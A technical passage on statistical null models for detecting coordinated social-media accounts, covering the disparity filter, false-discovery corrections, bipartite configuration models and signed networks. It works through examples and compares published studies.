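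### The disparity filter

Many analysts use a simpler test, the disparity filter, which needs no fitting. It checks, one account at a time, whether any of the account's links takes an unusually large share of its activity.

Its null model resembles a stick broken at random. If an account has k links, k − 1 random cuts divide the stick into k pieces, and the length of each piece stands for the share of the account's reposts that goes to one partner. The chance that a given piece is at least as long as an observed share f is

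(1 − f)^(k−1).

If Ana reposts ten accounts and 30 of her 100 reposts are of Ben's posts, the p-value is 0.7^9, or about 0.04. The filter then repeats the test from Ben's side, using Ana's share of the reposts he receives and the number of accounts that repost him. It keeps the link if either p-value is below the cut-off.

Each of these tests uses information about only one of the two accounts. Suppose Ben runs a national broadcaster that attracts 30% of everyone's reposts. His popularity then fully explains why 30% of Ana's reposts go to him, but the test from her side still flags the link because it treats all ten of her partners as equally attractive. A configuration model would use both accounts' strengths. Sagarra and colleagues (2014) also show that when the only constraint is every node's strength, even very active nodes should not be expected to divide their weight equally among their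 partners.

*Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (Han, Turrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the filter to English-language Twitter posts about COVID-19 from March 2020 to February 2023. The network had 13.9 million accounts and 72.3 million links, representing about 113.7 million reposts. With a cut-off of 0.05, the filter kept 2.2 million links (3.0%), which carried 26.4% of the reposts and connected about 0.8 million accounts.

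Fewer than 5% of the links passed a test at the 5% level, even though each link had two chances to pass, because the broken-stick model assumes continuous weights and these links averaged only 1.6 reposts. An account that reposts many others once each gives all its links a p-value near 0.37, and Han and colleagues found a large concentration of links around that value. An account with only one partner cannot be tested from its own side, so they kept its link only if it passed from the partner's side.

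The filter was meant to shrink the data and focus on accounts likely to gain followers from being reposted, and it did this well. The smaller network kept about a quarter of the factual, misleading and uncertain reposts alike. But the filter can make amplification harder to detect. It was more likely to remove accounts that a bot detector had flagged, and it kept about 22% of consistently verified accounts but only 5% of unverified ones. A campaign of a thousand accounts that each repost a client once or twice creates no heavy links, so the filter could remove most of it.

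### Correcting for millions of tests

Testing each direction separately doubles the number of comparisons, so 10,000 accounts require about 100 million tests. If the null model is correct for every pair and the p-values are uniform, a cut-off of 0.05 produces about 5 million false alarms.

With counts, the p-values are not uniform, and the actual number of false positives is usually lower than the significance threshold implies. Suppose 10,000 equally active and equally popular accounts make a million reposts at random. Each ordered pair then has an expected weight of about 0.01. Under the geometric model, the chance of one or more reposts is 0.0099, so a single repost gives a p-value below 0.05. The test would flag all of the roughly 990,000 links in the network, even though no accounts had coordinated.

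The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 100 million tests and an overall level of 0.05, a pair is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100,000,000 = 5 × 10^−10. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the network at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also misses many real departures from the null model.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false alarms. The analyst:

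1. sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/m;
3. finds the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and flags that pair and all those before it.

For example, five tests might have p-values of 0.001, 0.024, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.6, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth is the largest p-value within its limit, so the procedure flags the first four, including 0.024, which exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

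In a large network the gain can be enormous. If the procedure flags 10,000 of 100 million pairs, its effective cut-off is 10,000 × 0.05/100,000,000 = 5 × 10^−6, which is 10,000 times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, no more than about 500 of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. For a pair with two expected reposts, the smallest weight that counts as significant is:

| Cut-off | Geometric | Poisson |
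|---|---|---|
| 0.05, uncorrected | 8 | 6 |
| 5 × 10^−6, Benjamini–Hochberg in this example | 31 | 12 |
| 5 × 10^−10, Bonferroni | 53 | 16 |

Correcting for multiple testing makes the choice between geometric and Poisson counts more important, because it moves the significance threshold further into the tail, where the two distributions differ most.

Testing only the pairs with at least one repost eases the multiple-testing burden, but it is legitimate only if the p-values also take the link's existence as given, as r^(n−1) does in the enhanced model. If the p-values cover the link's existence, m must include the pairs with no reposts too. Otherwise the analyst has selected pairs that already look active and judged them as if they were a random sample.

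Such small cut-offs are also a reason to prefer models with a formula for the p-value. A researcher who estimates p-values from a million random networks cannot reliably measure p-values much below one in a million, and would need billions of networks to reach the Bonferroni level. Cirulli and colleagues, who controlled the false discovery rate, calculated the p-values of individual weights directly. They sampled random networks only for the overlaps between pairs of nodes, for which they found no formula.

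The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Link weights in the soft models are independent once the parameters are fixed, so the procedure suits them well. But a false discovery is a flagged pair that behaves as the null model describes. Two friends who repost each other more than the model predicts count as a true discovery, so a false discovery rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of the flagged pairs are coordinated.

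## Testing whether accounts share too many posts, hashtags or links

A test of direct reposting misses accounts that share the same posts, hashtags or links without reposting each other. The raw projection of an account-item network is usually too dense to help, because it links any two accounts with even one item in common. In *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2017) used 943 people's ratings of 1,559 films and linked two films whenever at least one person had rated both favourably, which joined 58% of all pairs.

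The next step was to keep only the pairs with more admirers in common than a null model predicts. The main null model was the bipartite configuration model (BiCM), which preserves the activity of each account and the popularity of each item. The same test works for pairs of accounts that share the same posts, hashtags or web links.

### From shared items to validated links

Let m_iα be 1 if account i used item α at least once, and 0 otherwise. The degree k_i of an account is then the number of different items it used, and the degree h_α of an item is the number of accounts that used it. The BiCM is the maximum-entropy ensemble that keeps all these degrees on average. Its derivation is the same as for directed networks, and the probability that account i uses item α is

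p_iα = x_i y_α / (1 + x_i y_α).

The fit chooses x and y so that each account's probabilities add up to k_i and each item's add up to h_α.

The model ignores repetition, so a hashtag that an account used fifty times counts once. This makes no difference for reposts, since an account normally reposts a given post only once. For hashtags and links, the model discards information that Silva and colleagues' shuffle keeps.

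The number of items that two accounts i and j share is

V_ij = Σ_α m_iα m_jα.

Links in the BiCM are independent, so accounts i and j both use item α with probability p_iα p_jα, and their expected overlap is the sum of these products over all items. The overlap follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of independent events that occur when each can have a different probability. If all the probabilities are equal, it becomes the ordinary binomial.

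A program can build the distribution one item at a time. If f(n) is the probability of n shared items so far, then adding an item that both accounts use with probability π gives

f_new(n) = (1 − π) f(n) + π f(n − 1).

Saracco and colleagues get the same distribution with a Fourier transform. The p-value is the sum of f(n) over all n at or above the observed overlap. The analyst repeats the calculation for every pair of accounts, corrects for the number of tests (Saracco and colleagues use Benjamini–Hochberg at a level of 0.01), and keeps the significant pairs as validated links.

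These overlaps are not independent, since Ana's overlaps with Ben and with Carla both depend on what Ana reposted. Saracco and colleagues write that Benjamini–Hochberg controls false discoveries however the tests depend on each other, but its standard guarantee covers only some kinds of dependence, so the nominal error rate is only approximate here.

### How viral posts change the answer

Suppose 900 accounts each repost 20 of 100 posts, and two of them, Ana and Ben, have 10 reposts in common. If all posts are equally popular, each account reposts each post with probability 0.2. Both Ana and Ben repost a given post with probability 0.04, so they should share 4 posts on average. The chance that they share 10 or more is about 0.007, which would look suspicious in a single test.

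Now suppose that ten of the posts went viral and drew 810 reposts each, while the other 90 drew 110 each. The total is still 18,000, and Ana and Ben are as active as before. The BiCM now gives each account a probability of 0.9 of reposting any viral post and 0.122 of reposting any other. The expected overlap is

10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.122² ≈ 8.1 + 1.3 = 9.4.

The chance of 10 or more shared posts is about 0.48, so the popularity of ten posts is enough to explain an overlap that seemed improbable when all posts were equally popular. Ana and Ben would now need to share 14 posts, rather than 10, for a single-test p-value below 0.01.

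Saracco and colleagues point out that if every account reposted a post, it adds exactly one to the overlap between every pair of accounts in both the data and the null model, so the analyst can remove it beforehand.

However, V counts shared posts without regard to which posts they are. Say Carla and Dan each reposted six viral posts and 14 others, and have two viral posts and eight others in common. Their overlap is also 10, so their p-value is also 0.48. But if we test only the 90 ordinary posts, the expected overlap is 1.3 and the chance of eight or more is about 0.00006. Testing all posts together can therefore miss a pair that shares many obscure ones. Testing popular and obscure items separately would help, if the analyst chooses the dividing line before seeing the results and corrects for the extra tests.

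### Approximations for large datasets

Exact distributions take a long time to compute when there are millions of posts and pairs of accounts. In the BiCM, accounts with the same degree have the same parameter, so the program needs only one distribution for each combination of two degrees. This shortcut doesn't change the p-values, unlike other ways of reducing the computation.

The Poisson approximation needs only the expected overlap. *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) and *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) both use it for Italian Twitter data, on the grounds that their networks are sparse. It works well if two accounts are unlikely to share any given item. With equally popular posts, it gives Ana and Ben a p-value of 0.008 instead of 0.007. With the ten viral posts, it gives a chance of about 0.1 for 14 or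 more shared posts, when the true value is about 0.01. Nearly everyone reposts the viral posts, so the number that two accounts share varies much less than a Poisson count would, which makes the test too cautious here.

Approximating the exact distribution with a normal curve can also validate too few links. When Saracco and colleagues used a normal curve corrected for skewness to link countries that export the same products, they missed about 20% of the links that the exact distribution had validated.

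A third approximation replaces the fitted link probability with k_i h_α / m, where m is the number of links in the bipartite network. This is the bipartite version of the shortcut for directed networks. It too can exceed 1 even in a sparse network, although *Flow of online misinformation* justifies it by noting that only 0.36% of the possible links in its network exist. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, checked three datasets and found that the shortcut exceeded 1 for 12% of the possible links in the densest, 0.6% in the second densest and none in the sparsest.

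The shortcut does show clearly why popularity matters. If N is the number of items, the expected overlap becomes

(k_i k_j / N) × (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the variance of the items' degrees divided by the square of their mean. The first factor is the overlap for equally popular items, and ρ measures how unequal their popularity is. In the example with viral posts, the first factor is 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 and ρ is 1.36, which again gives 9.4. (The shortcut is exact here because all the accounts are equally active.)

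### Overlap without joint action

The test can also be applied to nodes other than accounts and posts. *Extracting significant signal of news consumption from social networks* (Becatti, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2019) puts accounts verified by Twitter, such as those of politicians or newspapers, on one side and ordinary accounts on the other. It links two verified accounts if more ordinary accounts interacted with both through reposts than the BiCM predicts. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026) uses the same test for the Italian COVID-19 debate. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) applies it to communities on Reddit and on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and links those that share unexpectedly many users.

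In all three studies, a validated link means that two accounts or communities share an audience, not that they work together. Validated links between individuals do not imply coordination either. In the film ratings, Saracco and colleagues found validated groups of family films, classic Hollywood films and films released in 1996, the year before the ratings began. The obvious explanation is that some people like musicals and others like Hitchcock. Linking the viewers instead of the films also produced several groups, which age, gender, occupation and postcode did not explain. Like Silva and colleagues' shuffle, the BiCM does not constrain shared interests.

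### From author to reposter

The overlap between two accounts has no direction, so it doesn't show who spreads whose posts. To find that out, Becatti and colleagues built a directed bipartite network from about a million posts around the 2018 Italian election. Links run from each account to the posts it wrote, and from each post to the accounts that reposted it. The flow from Ben to Ana is the number of Ben's posts that Ana reposted. This equals the weight of the link from Ana to Ben in a repost network, but the null model is different.

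Twitter credited every repost to the original author, so if Ana reposted Ben's post after seeing Carla's repost of it, the data still show a flow from Ben to Ana. Becatti and colleagues left out accounts' reposts of their own posts, which made up about 1% of the total.

Their null model was the bipartite directed configuration model (BiDCM). It keeps the number of posts that each account wrote and the number it reposted, as well as each post's number of authors and number of reposters. Writing and reposting are independent in this model, so each has its own probability:

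- account i wrote post p with probability q_ip = x_i y_p / (1 + x_i y_p);
- account j reposted post p with probability r_jp = u_j v_p / (1 + u_j v_p).

Every post has exactly one author, so all posts have the same value of y. The probability that Ben wrote a given post is therefore the same for every post, namely his share of all posts. If Ben wrote w of the N posts and Ana reposted s of them, the expected flow is

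Σ_p (w/N) r_Ana,p = w × s / N,

because Ana's repost probabilities add up to s. The analyst can calculate this without fitting anything.

The constraints are soft, so a post in a random network can have no author or several. If the network has many authors, about 37% of posts would have none. *Flow of online misinformation* says that such networks are unphysical but that the average number of authors is correct.

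Suppose there are 10,000 posts, of which Ben wrote 50 and Ana reposted 200. The expected flow is 1. If Ana reposted 10 of Ben's posts, the Poisson p-value is about 10^−7, and the link would remain significant after correction for multiple testing, even in a fairly large network.

The formula for the expected flow doesn't contain any post's popularity, although Becatti and colleagues say that this test discounts how viral the posts are. Popularity cancels out because the null model spreads Ben's authorship evenly over all posts. With the Poisson approximation, the p-value depends only on the observed flow, w, s and N.

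This matters if Ben is famous. Suppose the 10,000 posts drew 100,000 reposts in total, including 5,000 of Ben's 50 posts. The event model for weighted networks uses the reposts Ben received instead of the posts he wrote, and predicts 200 × 5,000 / 100,000 = 10 reposts by Ana. She reposted him 10 times, so Ben's popularity is enough to explain her reposting. A validated flow in the BiDCM may therefore show only that many users repost the author.

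One remedy is to keep each post's real author fixed and add up Ana's repost probabilities for each of Ben's posts. In the example, each of Ben's posts drew 100 reposts, so Ana would repost each with a probability of about 0.2, and the expected flow would again be about 10.

The result also depends on which posts the analyst includes. Becatti and colleagues counted only posts that someone had reposted. *The role of bot squads* also includes posts that nobody reposted, to distinguish accounts that repost everything an author writes from those that repost selectively. Suppose the example had 30,000 of these additional posts. If Ben wrote none of them, Ana's expected flow from him would fall from 1 to 0.25. If he wrote 1,000 of them, it would rise to 5.25.

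### Four versions of the null model

Researchers use four closely related null models for undirected overlap. The models differ in whether they preserve only the accounts' degrees or the items' degrees too, and in whether they preserve degrees exactly or on average.

| | Accounts' degrees only | Accounts' and items' degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly (hard constraints) | Hypergeometric | Curveball |
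| On average (soft constraints) | Partial model (BiPCM) | BiCM |

In the hypergeometric model, each account i draws exactly its observed number of items, k_i, at random, with all items equally likely. In the partial model, account i uses each of the N items with probability k_i/N, so the overlap between accounts i and j follows a binomial distribution. The average overlap is k_i k_j / N in both models, but overlaps vary more in the partial model because the number of items each account uses can also vary.

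For Ana and Ben, who each reposted 20 of 100 posts, the number of shared posts has a variance of 3.8 in the partial model and 2.6 in the hypergeometric model. The p-values for 10 shared posts are 0.007 and 0.0006, respectively. The difference almost disappears when accounts use only a tiny fraction of the items. If each had reposted 200 of 100,000 posts, the two variances would differ by about 0.4%.

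A null model could also keep only the items' degrees. The number of shared items would then have the same distribution for every pair of accounts, so the test would apply a single cut-off to all pairs, and very active accounts would exceed it most easily. Saracco and colleagues conclude that a null model must keep at least the degrees of the nodes being linked, which here are the accounts.

Another possible fix for the hypergeometric model is to split the items into classes of equal popularity and test each class separately. *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (Cimini, Carra and colleagues, 2021) warns that if popularity varies widely, this produces many classes with very little data in each. When Saracco and colleagues tried such a method on the trade data, with its Bonferroni correction, they found no significant links in any year.

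Curveball generates random networks with exactly the observed degrees. It repeats the following steps many times:

1. pick two accounts at random;
2. set aside the items that both of them used, and pool the items that only one of them used;
3. deal the pool back at random, so that each account ends up with as many items as it had before.

If Ana reposted posts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and Ben reposted 3, 4 and 5, both keep posts 3 and 4. Ana then gets two of posts 1, 2 and 5 at random, and Ben gets the remaining one. This exchange doesn't change their overlap, but later exchanges with other accounts will.

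The algorithm mixes faster than swapping single links, and it can sample all networks with the required degrees equally often. This removes two drawbacks of older rewiring methods, but the analyst still has to estimate p-values by counting random networks. *backbone* (2019), which presents a software package of that name, gives an example from the US Senate. Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren had co-sponsored 98 of the same bills, significantly more than in 1,000 random networks. A Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires far more random networks, about 485,000 for the 24,238 pairs of countries in Catalano and Mantegna's trade data.

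*Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone* (Neal, Domagalski and Sagan, 2021) compares the hard model that keeps both sets of degrees exactly with four faster substitutes. It recommends the stochastic degree sequence model when the hard model is impractical. Like the BiCM, this model keeps both sets of degrees on average.

### How much the choice matters

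In July 2026, Catalano and Mantegna compared the four versions on data from outside social media. They linked 66 organisms that share gene families, 226 countries that export the same products and 508 ingredients that appear in the same recipes. Their benchmark was the set of links that Curveball validated with a Bonferroni correction at 0.05. In the table, "extra" links are false positives relative to that benchmark and "missed" links are false negatives.

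| Data | ρ | Links under Curveball | BiCM: extra / missed | Partial: extra / missed | Hypergeometric: extra / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 0.87 | 882 | 0 / 278 | 1,139 / 0 | 1,185 / 0 |
| Countries | 0.26 | 672 | 0 / 381 | 235 / 0 | 860 / 0 |
| Ingredients | 0.02 | 373 | 0 / 145 | 0 / 137 | 0 / 80 |

The BiCM never added a link that Curveball rejected, but it missed between 32% and 57% of the links that Curveball accepted. For organisms and countries, the two models that ignore item popularity found every link that Curveball accepted, but they also added many more. The hypergeometric model validated 2,067 of the 2,145 possible pairs of organisms, which makes it almost useless as a filter there.

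Catalano and Mantegna attribute most of these differences to the mean and variance of the overlap in each model. Underestimating the mean makes observed overlaps look too exceptional, so the test accepts too many links, while overestimating the variance makes large overlaps look less exceptional, so it accepts too few. For organisms and countries, the BiCM came closest to Curveball's mean but overestimated the variance, while the hypergeometric model came closest to Curveball's variance but underestimated the mean. The partial model misestimated both, but the errors partly cancelled, so it added fewer links than the hypergeometric model.

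The ingredients behaved differently because recipes vary little in length, so keeping their degrees makes little difference. All three models slightly overestimated the mean here, probably because none of them fixes the length of a recipe exactly. A recipe with six ingredients always contains 15 pairs, but if its length varies randomly around six, the average number of pairs is closer to 18.

The same effect should appear with posts that have few reposters. A post with a single reposter cannot create any overlap, but in the BiCM it sometimes gets two or more, which adds a little to the expected overlap. This probably matters little if viral posts account for most of the overlap, but it could matter more in a dataset of obscure web links, where it would make the BiCM even more conservative.

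Popularity is typically far more unequal on social media than in any of these datasets, since a few posts draw thousands of reposts and most draw hardly any. The partial and hypergeometric models are therefore poorly suited to finding coordinated accounts, because they would flag people who merely reposted the same viral posts. Saracco and colleagues accept the partial model as an approximation when the standard deviation of the items' degrees is less than half their mean, which corresponds to ρ below 0.25. The trade data in the newer comparison are just above that limit, and about a quarter of the links that the partial model validated were extra.

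The BiCM is the safer default, and it may miss less on social media than these figures suggest. The organisms had 26% of all possible links to gene families and the countries had 11% of all possible links to products, but accounts usually repost a much smaller share of the posts in circulation. The extra variance from soft constraints shrinks with that share, although none of the three datasets can be used to measure by how much.

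Catalano and Mantegna also tried combining the BiCM's mean with the hypergeometric variance. This hybrid missed 121 links for organisms, 21 for countries and 82 for ingredients, and found 100 extra links, all for countries. They tested it on the same three datasets that they had drawn the idea from, so it still needs testing on new data.

All these counts measure agreement with Curveball. Catalano and Mantegna stress that Curveball is a benchmark, not the truth. They chose it because it keeps the most information about the observed network.

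### Matching the number of links

Cimini and colleagues compared the same four models in 2021, using 307 scientific fields and the countries that specialise in them. At the same significance threshold, the number of validated links differed by up to a factor of ten, with the BiCM validating the fewest and the hypergeometric model the most. For some pairs of fields, such as finance and applied psychology, some models validated a link but others did not.

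Cimini and colleagues then gave each of the four models its own threshold so that all four kept the same number of links, which made the resulting networks much more similar. They propose using the number of links at which the models' groupings of the network match best, a method they call meta-validation. In their data, the groupings matched best when each model kept about 20% of all pairs, which gave four groups of related fields.

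Setting a target number of links is reasonable for mapping science, where one expects many fields to be related, but it suits the search for coordinated accounts much less well. Among 10,000 accounts, linking 20% of all pairs would produce about 10 million links. More importantly, a target number, like a percentile threshold, always produces links, even if no accounts are coordinated, and it doesn't control the false discovery rate.

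For coordination, it makes more sense to keep the corrected threshold and check whether a finding holds under a different null model. If the dataset is small enough for Curveball, the analyst can run it alongside the BiCM. Pairs that only Curveball validates are weaker candidates, because their significance depends on holding every account's activity and every item's popularity exactly fixed.

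## Adding support and hostility: signed networks

A repost usually supports the account it came from, while a reply may attack it. Suppose Ana reposts 20 of Ben's posts and Carla sends hostile replies to the same 20. An unsigned interaction network links each of them to Ben with a weight of 20. An unsigned projection then links Ana to Carla because they interacted with the same 20 posts, even though they are on opposite sides. If Ben attracts far more interactions than a null model predicts, we can't tell from the count alone whether people are boosting or harassing him.

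One partial remedy is to separate the types of action. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes networks that use links of different colours for shared reposts and shared replies. But replies can be friendly or hostile, so each link also needs a positive or negative sign.

### Where the signs come from

Some sites collect signs directly. Users of Slashdot, a technology news site, could mark one another as friends or foes, and users of Epinions, a product review site, could list whom they trusted and distrusted. Votes for and against a bill also have signs, but ratings need a cut-off to separate negative from positive. FilmTrust, an online film community, had scores from 1 to 4, and Gallo, Saracco and Squartini (2025), in *Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks*, counted 1 and 2 as negative and 3 and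 4 as positive.

Replies on social media are rarely labelled as positive or negative. The analyst can treat reposts as positive and run the replies through a stance classifier, a program that estimates from the text whether a reply supports or opposes its target. Any mistakes in the signs then enter both the data and the null model. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model fixing the observed numbers of positive and negative links treats the signs as free of error.

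Classifier errors do the most damage when hostility is rare. If 500 of 10,000 replies are hostile and the classifier mislabels 10% of each kind, it correctly labels 450 replies as hostile but also labels 950 friendly replies as hostile. So 68% of the replies it labels hostile are friendly.

The effect on a test depends on which links the classifier gets wrong. Random errors reduce measured agreement. If two accounts take the same side on 20 posts, this classifier will show them agreeing on only 16.4 on average. If it consistently misreads one user's sarcasm, that user's number of hostile links will be too high, but the null model reproduces the inflated number, so the links don't look especially surprising. Errors that affect particular pairs are worse, because no constraint accounts for them. Friends who insult each other in jest will look like enemies. And if a hundred accounts post the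 same slogan, the classifier will probably give every copy the same sign, right or wrong, so a campaign of support could appear as a campaign of harassment with a very small p-value.

A sensible precaution is to have people label a sample of replies, estimate the error rates, and repeat the test many times with signs redrawn at those rates. In each repeat, identical texts should change sign together.

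### Four constraints per account

In *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks*, Gallo, Saracco and colleagues (2024) extended the directed configuration model to networks with positive and negative links. Their Signed Directed Configuration Model fixes the expected value of four numbers for each account: how many accounts it supports, how many it attacks, how many support it and how many attack it.

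Each ordered pair of accounts now has three possible states, so three accounts can form 729 networks instead of 64. Maximising the entropy gives the three states relative weights of 1 (no link), x_i z_j (i supports j) and y_i w_j (i attacks j). Here x_i and y_i reflect how many accounts i supports and attacks, while z_j and w_j reflect how many support and attack j. The probabilities are

- positive link: x_i z_j / (1 + x_i z_j + y_i w_j);
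- negative link: y_i w_j / (1 + x_i z_j + y_i w_j);
- no link: 1 / (1 + x_i z_j + y_i w_j).

For a pair with x_i z_j = 0.3 and y_i w_j = 0.1, the denominator is 1.4. The chance of a positive link is 0.3/1.4 = 0.214, the chance of a negative link is 0.071, and the chance of no link is 0.714.

With the same values, two ordinary configuration models, one for support and one for hostility, would give probabilities of 0.231 and 0.091, and both links would exist at once 2.1% of the time. The signed model allows at most one of the two links, so if Ana reposted nine of Ben's posts and attacked a tenth, the analyst has to pick one sign for the whole relationship or use a weighted model.

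As in the unsigned case, the fit makes every expected degree equal the observed one. This requires solving four equations per account by computer. Gallo and colleagues released SIMONA, a Matlab package that does this.

### Randomising the links or only the signs

The model also has a fixed-topology version, which keeps every observed link and randomises only its sign. A link from i to j is then positive with probability

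x_i z_j / (x_i z_j + y_i w_j),

which is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the same pair. (On real data the analyst fits this version separately, so the parameters usually take different values.)

Suppose an analyst picks eight accounts in advance, each with the values above, and finds that all eight attacked Ben. The free-topology model gives this a probability of 0.071^8, or about 7 × 10^−10. This is the chance that all eight have any link to Ben (about 4.4 × 10^−5) multiplied by the chance that eight existing links are all hostile (0.25^8, or about 1.5 × 10^−5). The fixed-topology model uses only the second probability.

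There may be an innocent reason why all eight interacted with Ben. *Social balance in directed networks* (Hao, Platnick and Kovács, 2024) notes that language, culture and recommendation algorithms limit who meets whom online, so a null model that lets links form anywhere can make patterns look more significant than they are. People also quarrel with those they meet. Zhang, Boichak and colleagues (2025) divided 24 signed networks into groups in *Mesoscale structures in signed networks*, using methods that do not assume groups are friendly inside and hostile to each other. In the most common arrangement, both positive and negative links were concentrated inside groups. The free-topology model has no groups, so the amount of hostility within many ordinary communities would look surprising under it.

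The fixed-topology version avoids this problem, but it discards any evidence in the choice of target. If eight strangers from different countries all contact an obscure user, the contact itself is suspicious. The free-topology version is appropriate if any of the accounts could plausibly have contacted any other, and the fixed-topology version if the question is why existing interactions are friendly or hostile. In a harassment case, both the contact and its hostility usually matter, and it is better to report the two results separately than to rely on their product.

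### Hostile people and hostile groups

Researchers have used signed null models mostly to test structural balance, a theory from social psychology. The strong form of the theory holds that triangles tend to have an even number of hostile links, as when two friends share an enemy, so triangles with one or three should be rarer than expected by chance. The weak form predicts this only for triangles with one hostile link, since three mutual enemies might belong to three different camps.

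Hao and Kovács (2023), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, showed how much the verdict depends on the null model. They analysed the Slashdot and Epinions data, a network of trust among Bitcoin traders, and relations among members of the US Congress. For Slashdot, four null models gave three different answers:

| Null model | What it keeps | Triangles rarer than expected |
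|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | Each account's total number of links | One hostile link |
| Sign shuffling | All links and the overall share of hostile ones | One hostile link |
| Signed rewiring | Each account's numbers of friendly and hostile links | Three hostile links |
| Maximum entropy | All links and, on average, each account's numbers of friendly and hostile links | One or three hostile links |

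Under the maximum-entropy model, the triangles in all four networks fitted the strong form of the theory. Hao and Kovács also built an artificial network of 3,000 nodes to be strongly balanced. Rewiring and sign shuffling failed to detect this balance, which is stronger evidence against them than the results from the real networks because the right answer was known. However, Hao and Kovács had deliberately weakened the correlation between the nodes' friendly and hostile degrees, a feature that these two models ignore. That correlation is also low in the real networks.

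This is because some people are much more hostile than others. About 24% of Slashdot's links are hostile, so sign shuffling makes a triangle entirely hostile with a probability of 0.24³, or about 0.014. Among three quarrelsome users whose links are each hostile with a probability of 0.6, the probability would be about 0.22. Sign shuffling therefore predicts too few triangles of mutual enemies, so the observed number does not look low by comparison.

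The same mistake would affect a search for coordination. Several habitually abusive users who all attack the same politician would look coordinated if the null model spread hostility evenly over all accounts. A signed null model for social media should at least preserve each account's number of hostile links.

Keeping the links fixed also matters for triangles. When Gallo and colleagues tested structural balance against random networks that kept only the total numbers of friendly and hostile links, every kind of triangle, balanced or not, was far more common in the data. This happened because real networks are full of triangles, so the comparison gave no information about the signs.

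Even how triangles are counted can change the result. Vaccario and colleagues examined two studies that applied sign shuffling to Slashdot but disagreed about two of the four kinds of triangle. One study counted a triangle several times if some of its members had links in both directions, which gave 1,508,105 triangles. Counting each triangle once gives 579,565, and this change alone reversed both disputed results.

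### Unreturned hostility

These triangle tests ignored the direction of links, and there is less agreement about what balance means when direction is included. Suppose Ana supports Ben, Ben supports Carla, and Carla attacks Ana. The triangle is unbalanced because it has one hostile link. But if support means looking up to someone and hostility means looking down on them, Carla ranks above Ben and Ben above Ana, so Carla's attack on Ana fits the ranking.

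Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied reciprocity between pairs of people in an online game, eleven Honduran villages and thirteen Spanish high schools. The signed model treats the two directions of a pair as independent. For example, if the probabilities of 0.214 for support and 0.071 for hostility apply in both directions, mutual support has a probability of 4.6% and mutual hostility 0.5%.

Under the free-topology models, mutual support and mutual hostility were both more common than expected in all three datasets, which fits a directed version of the weak form of balance theory. When Gallo and colleagues randomised only the signs, unreturned hostility was also more common than expected. They argue that unreturned feelings should count as unbalanced, so both balanced and unbalanced patterns were more common than expected. This left it unclear whether the data fit the theory until they merged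 the patterns into two broad classes.

Hao, Platnick and Kovács were more positive. They studied triangles in five online networks, using a null model that keeps all links. It also preserves each account's separate counts of one-way, mutual and conflicting links of each sign. The results fitted two of their proposed definitions of strong balance for directed networks. But their definitions differ over basic cases such as mutual hostility, which one treats as a hostile relationship and another as a kind of agreement. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that how to define directed balance and which null model to use both remain open questions.

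The data behind that dispute are useful to anyone looking for coordinated attacks, even without settling the dispute itself. Hao and colleagues report counts implying that players of Pardus, an online game among the five networks, returned 68% of friendly links in kind but only 14% of hostile ones. In the Honduran villages, people returned about 5% of hostile links. One-way hostility is normal, so a stream of unanswered attacks is weak evidence of an organised campaign.

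### Accounts that take the same side

In 2025, Gallo and colleagues developed a signed version of the validated projection for networks that link accounts to items. Their signature for a pair of accounts is the number of posts on which the two agreed (both reacted positively or both negatively) minus the number on which they disagreed. If both accounts reacted to the same 20 posts, the signature can range from −20 to 20.

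The null model keeps all links between accounts and posts, and randomises the signs in a way that preserves each account's and each post's numbers of positive and negative links on average. If the model gives i and j probabilities p_i and p_j of reacting positively to a given post, they agree on it with probability

p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

The number of agreements follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, as the overlap does in the unsigned projection. The two-sided test doubles the smaller tail probability and then applies a false discovery rate correction. Pairs that agree more than expected get a positive link, and pairs that disagree more than expected get a negative one.

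Suppose Ana and Ben reacted to the same 20 posts and each had a probability of 0.8 of reacting positively to any of them. They should agree on a post with probability 0.68, which gives an average of 13.6 agreements. The chance of 19 or more agreements is about 0.0047, and doubling it gives a p-value of about 0.009.

The formula printed in the paper needs a small correction so that the upper tail includes the observed value. It takes the tail as 1 − F, where F is the probability of a signature no larger than the observed one, which leaves the observed value out. This would reduce Ana and Ben's p-value to about 0.0009. It would also give two accounts that agreed on everything a p-value of zero, even if they had only one post in common.

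Gallo and colleagues applied the method to votes in the first ten US Congresses. For the House of Representatives, they gave two members a positive link if they agreed more often than they disagreed, and a negative link if they disagreed more often. This produced 27,922 positive and 18,512 negative links. The test left 16,897 positive and 16,323 negative links, removing 39% of the positive ones but only 12% of the negative ones. A likely reason is that many bills passed easily, so members agreed on them whether or not they were allies. The remaining links may well reflect party loyalty, which is organised openly.

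A second version of the method also counts a post that neither account reacted to as an agreement, and a post that only one reacted to as a disagreement. In the FilmTrust data, this made all 1,135,278 pairs of users positive before the test, because most people had rated few of the films. The test produced 62,057 positive and 56,803 negative links, but a negative link may only mean that two people watched different films. On social media, where every account ignores almost all posts, the version restricted to posts that both accounts reacted to is much easier to interpret.

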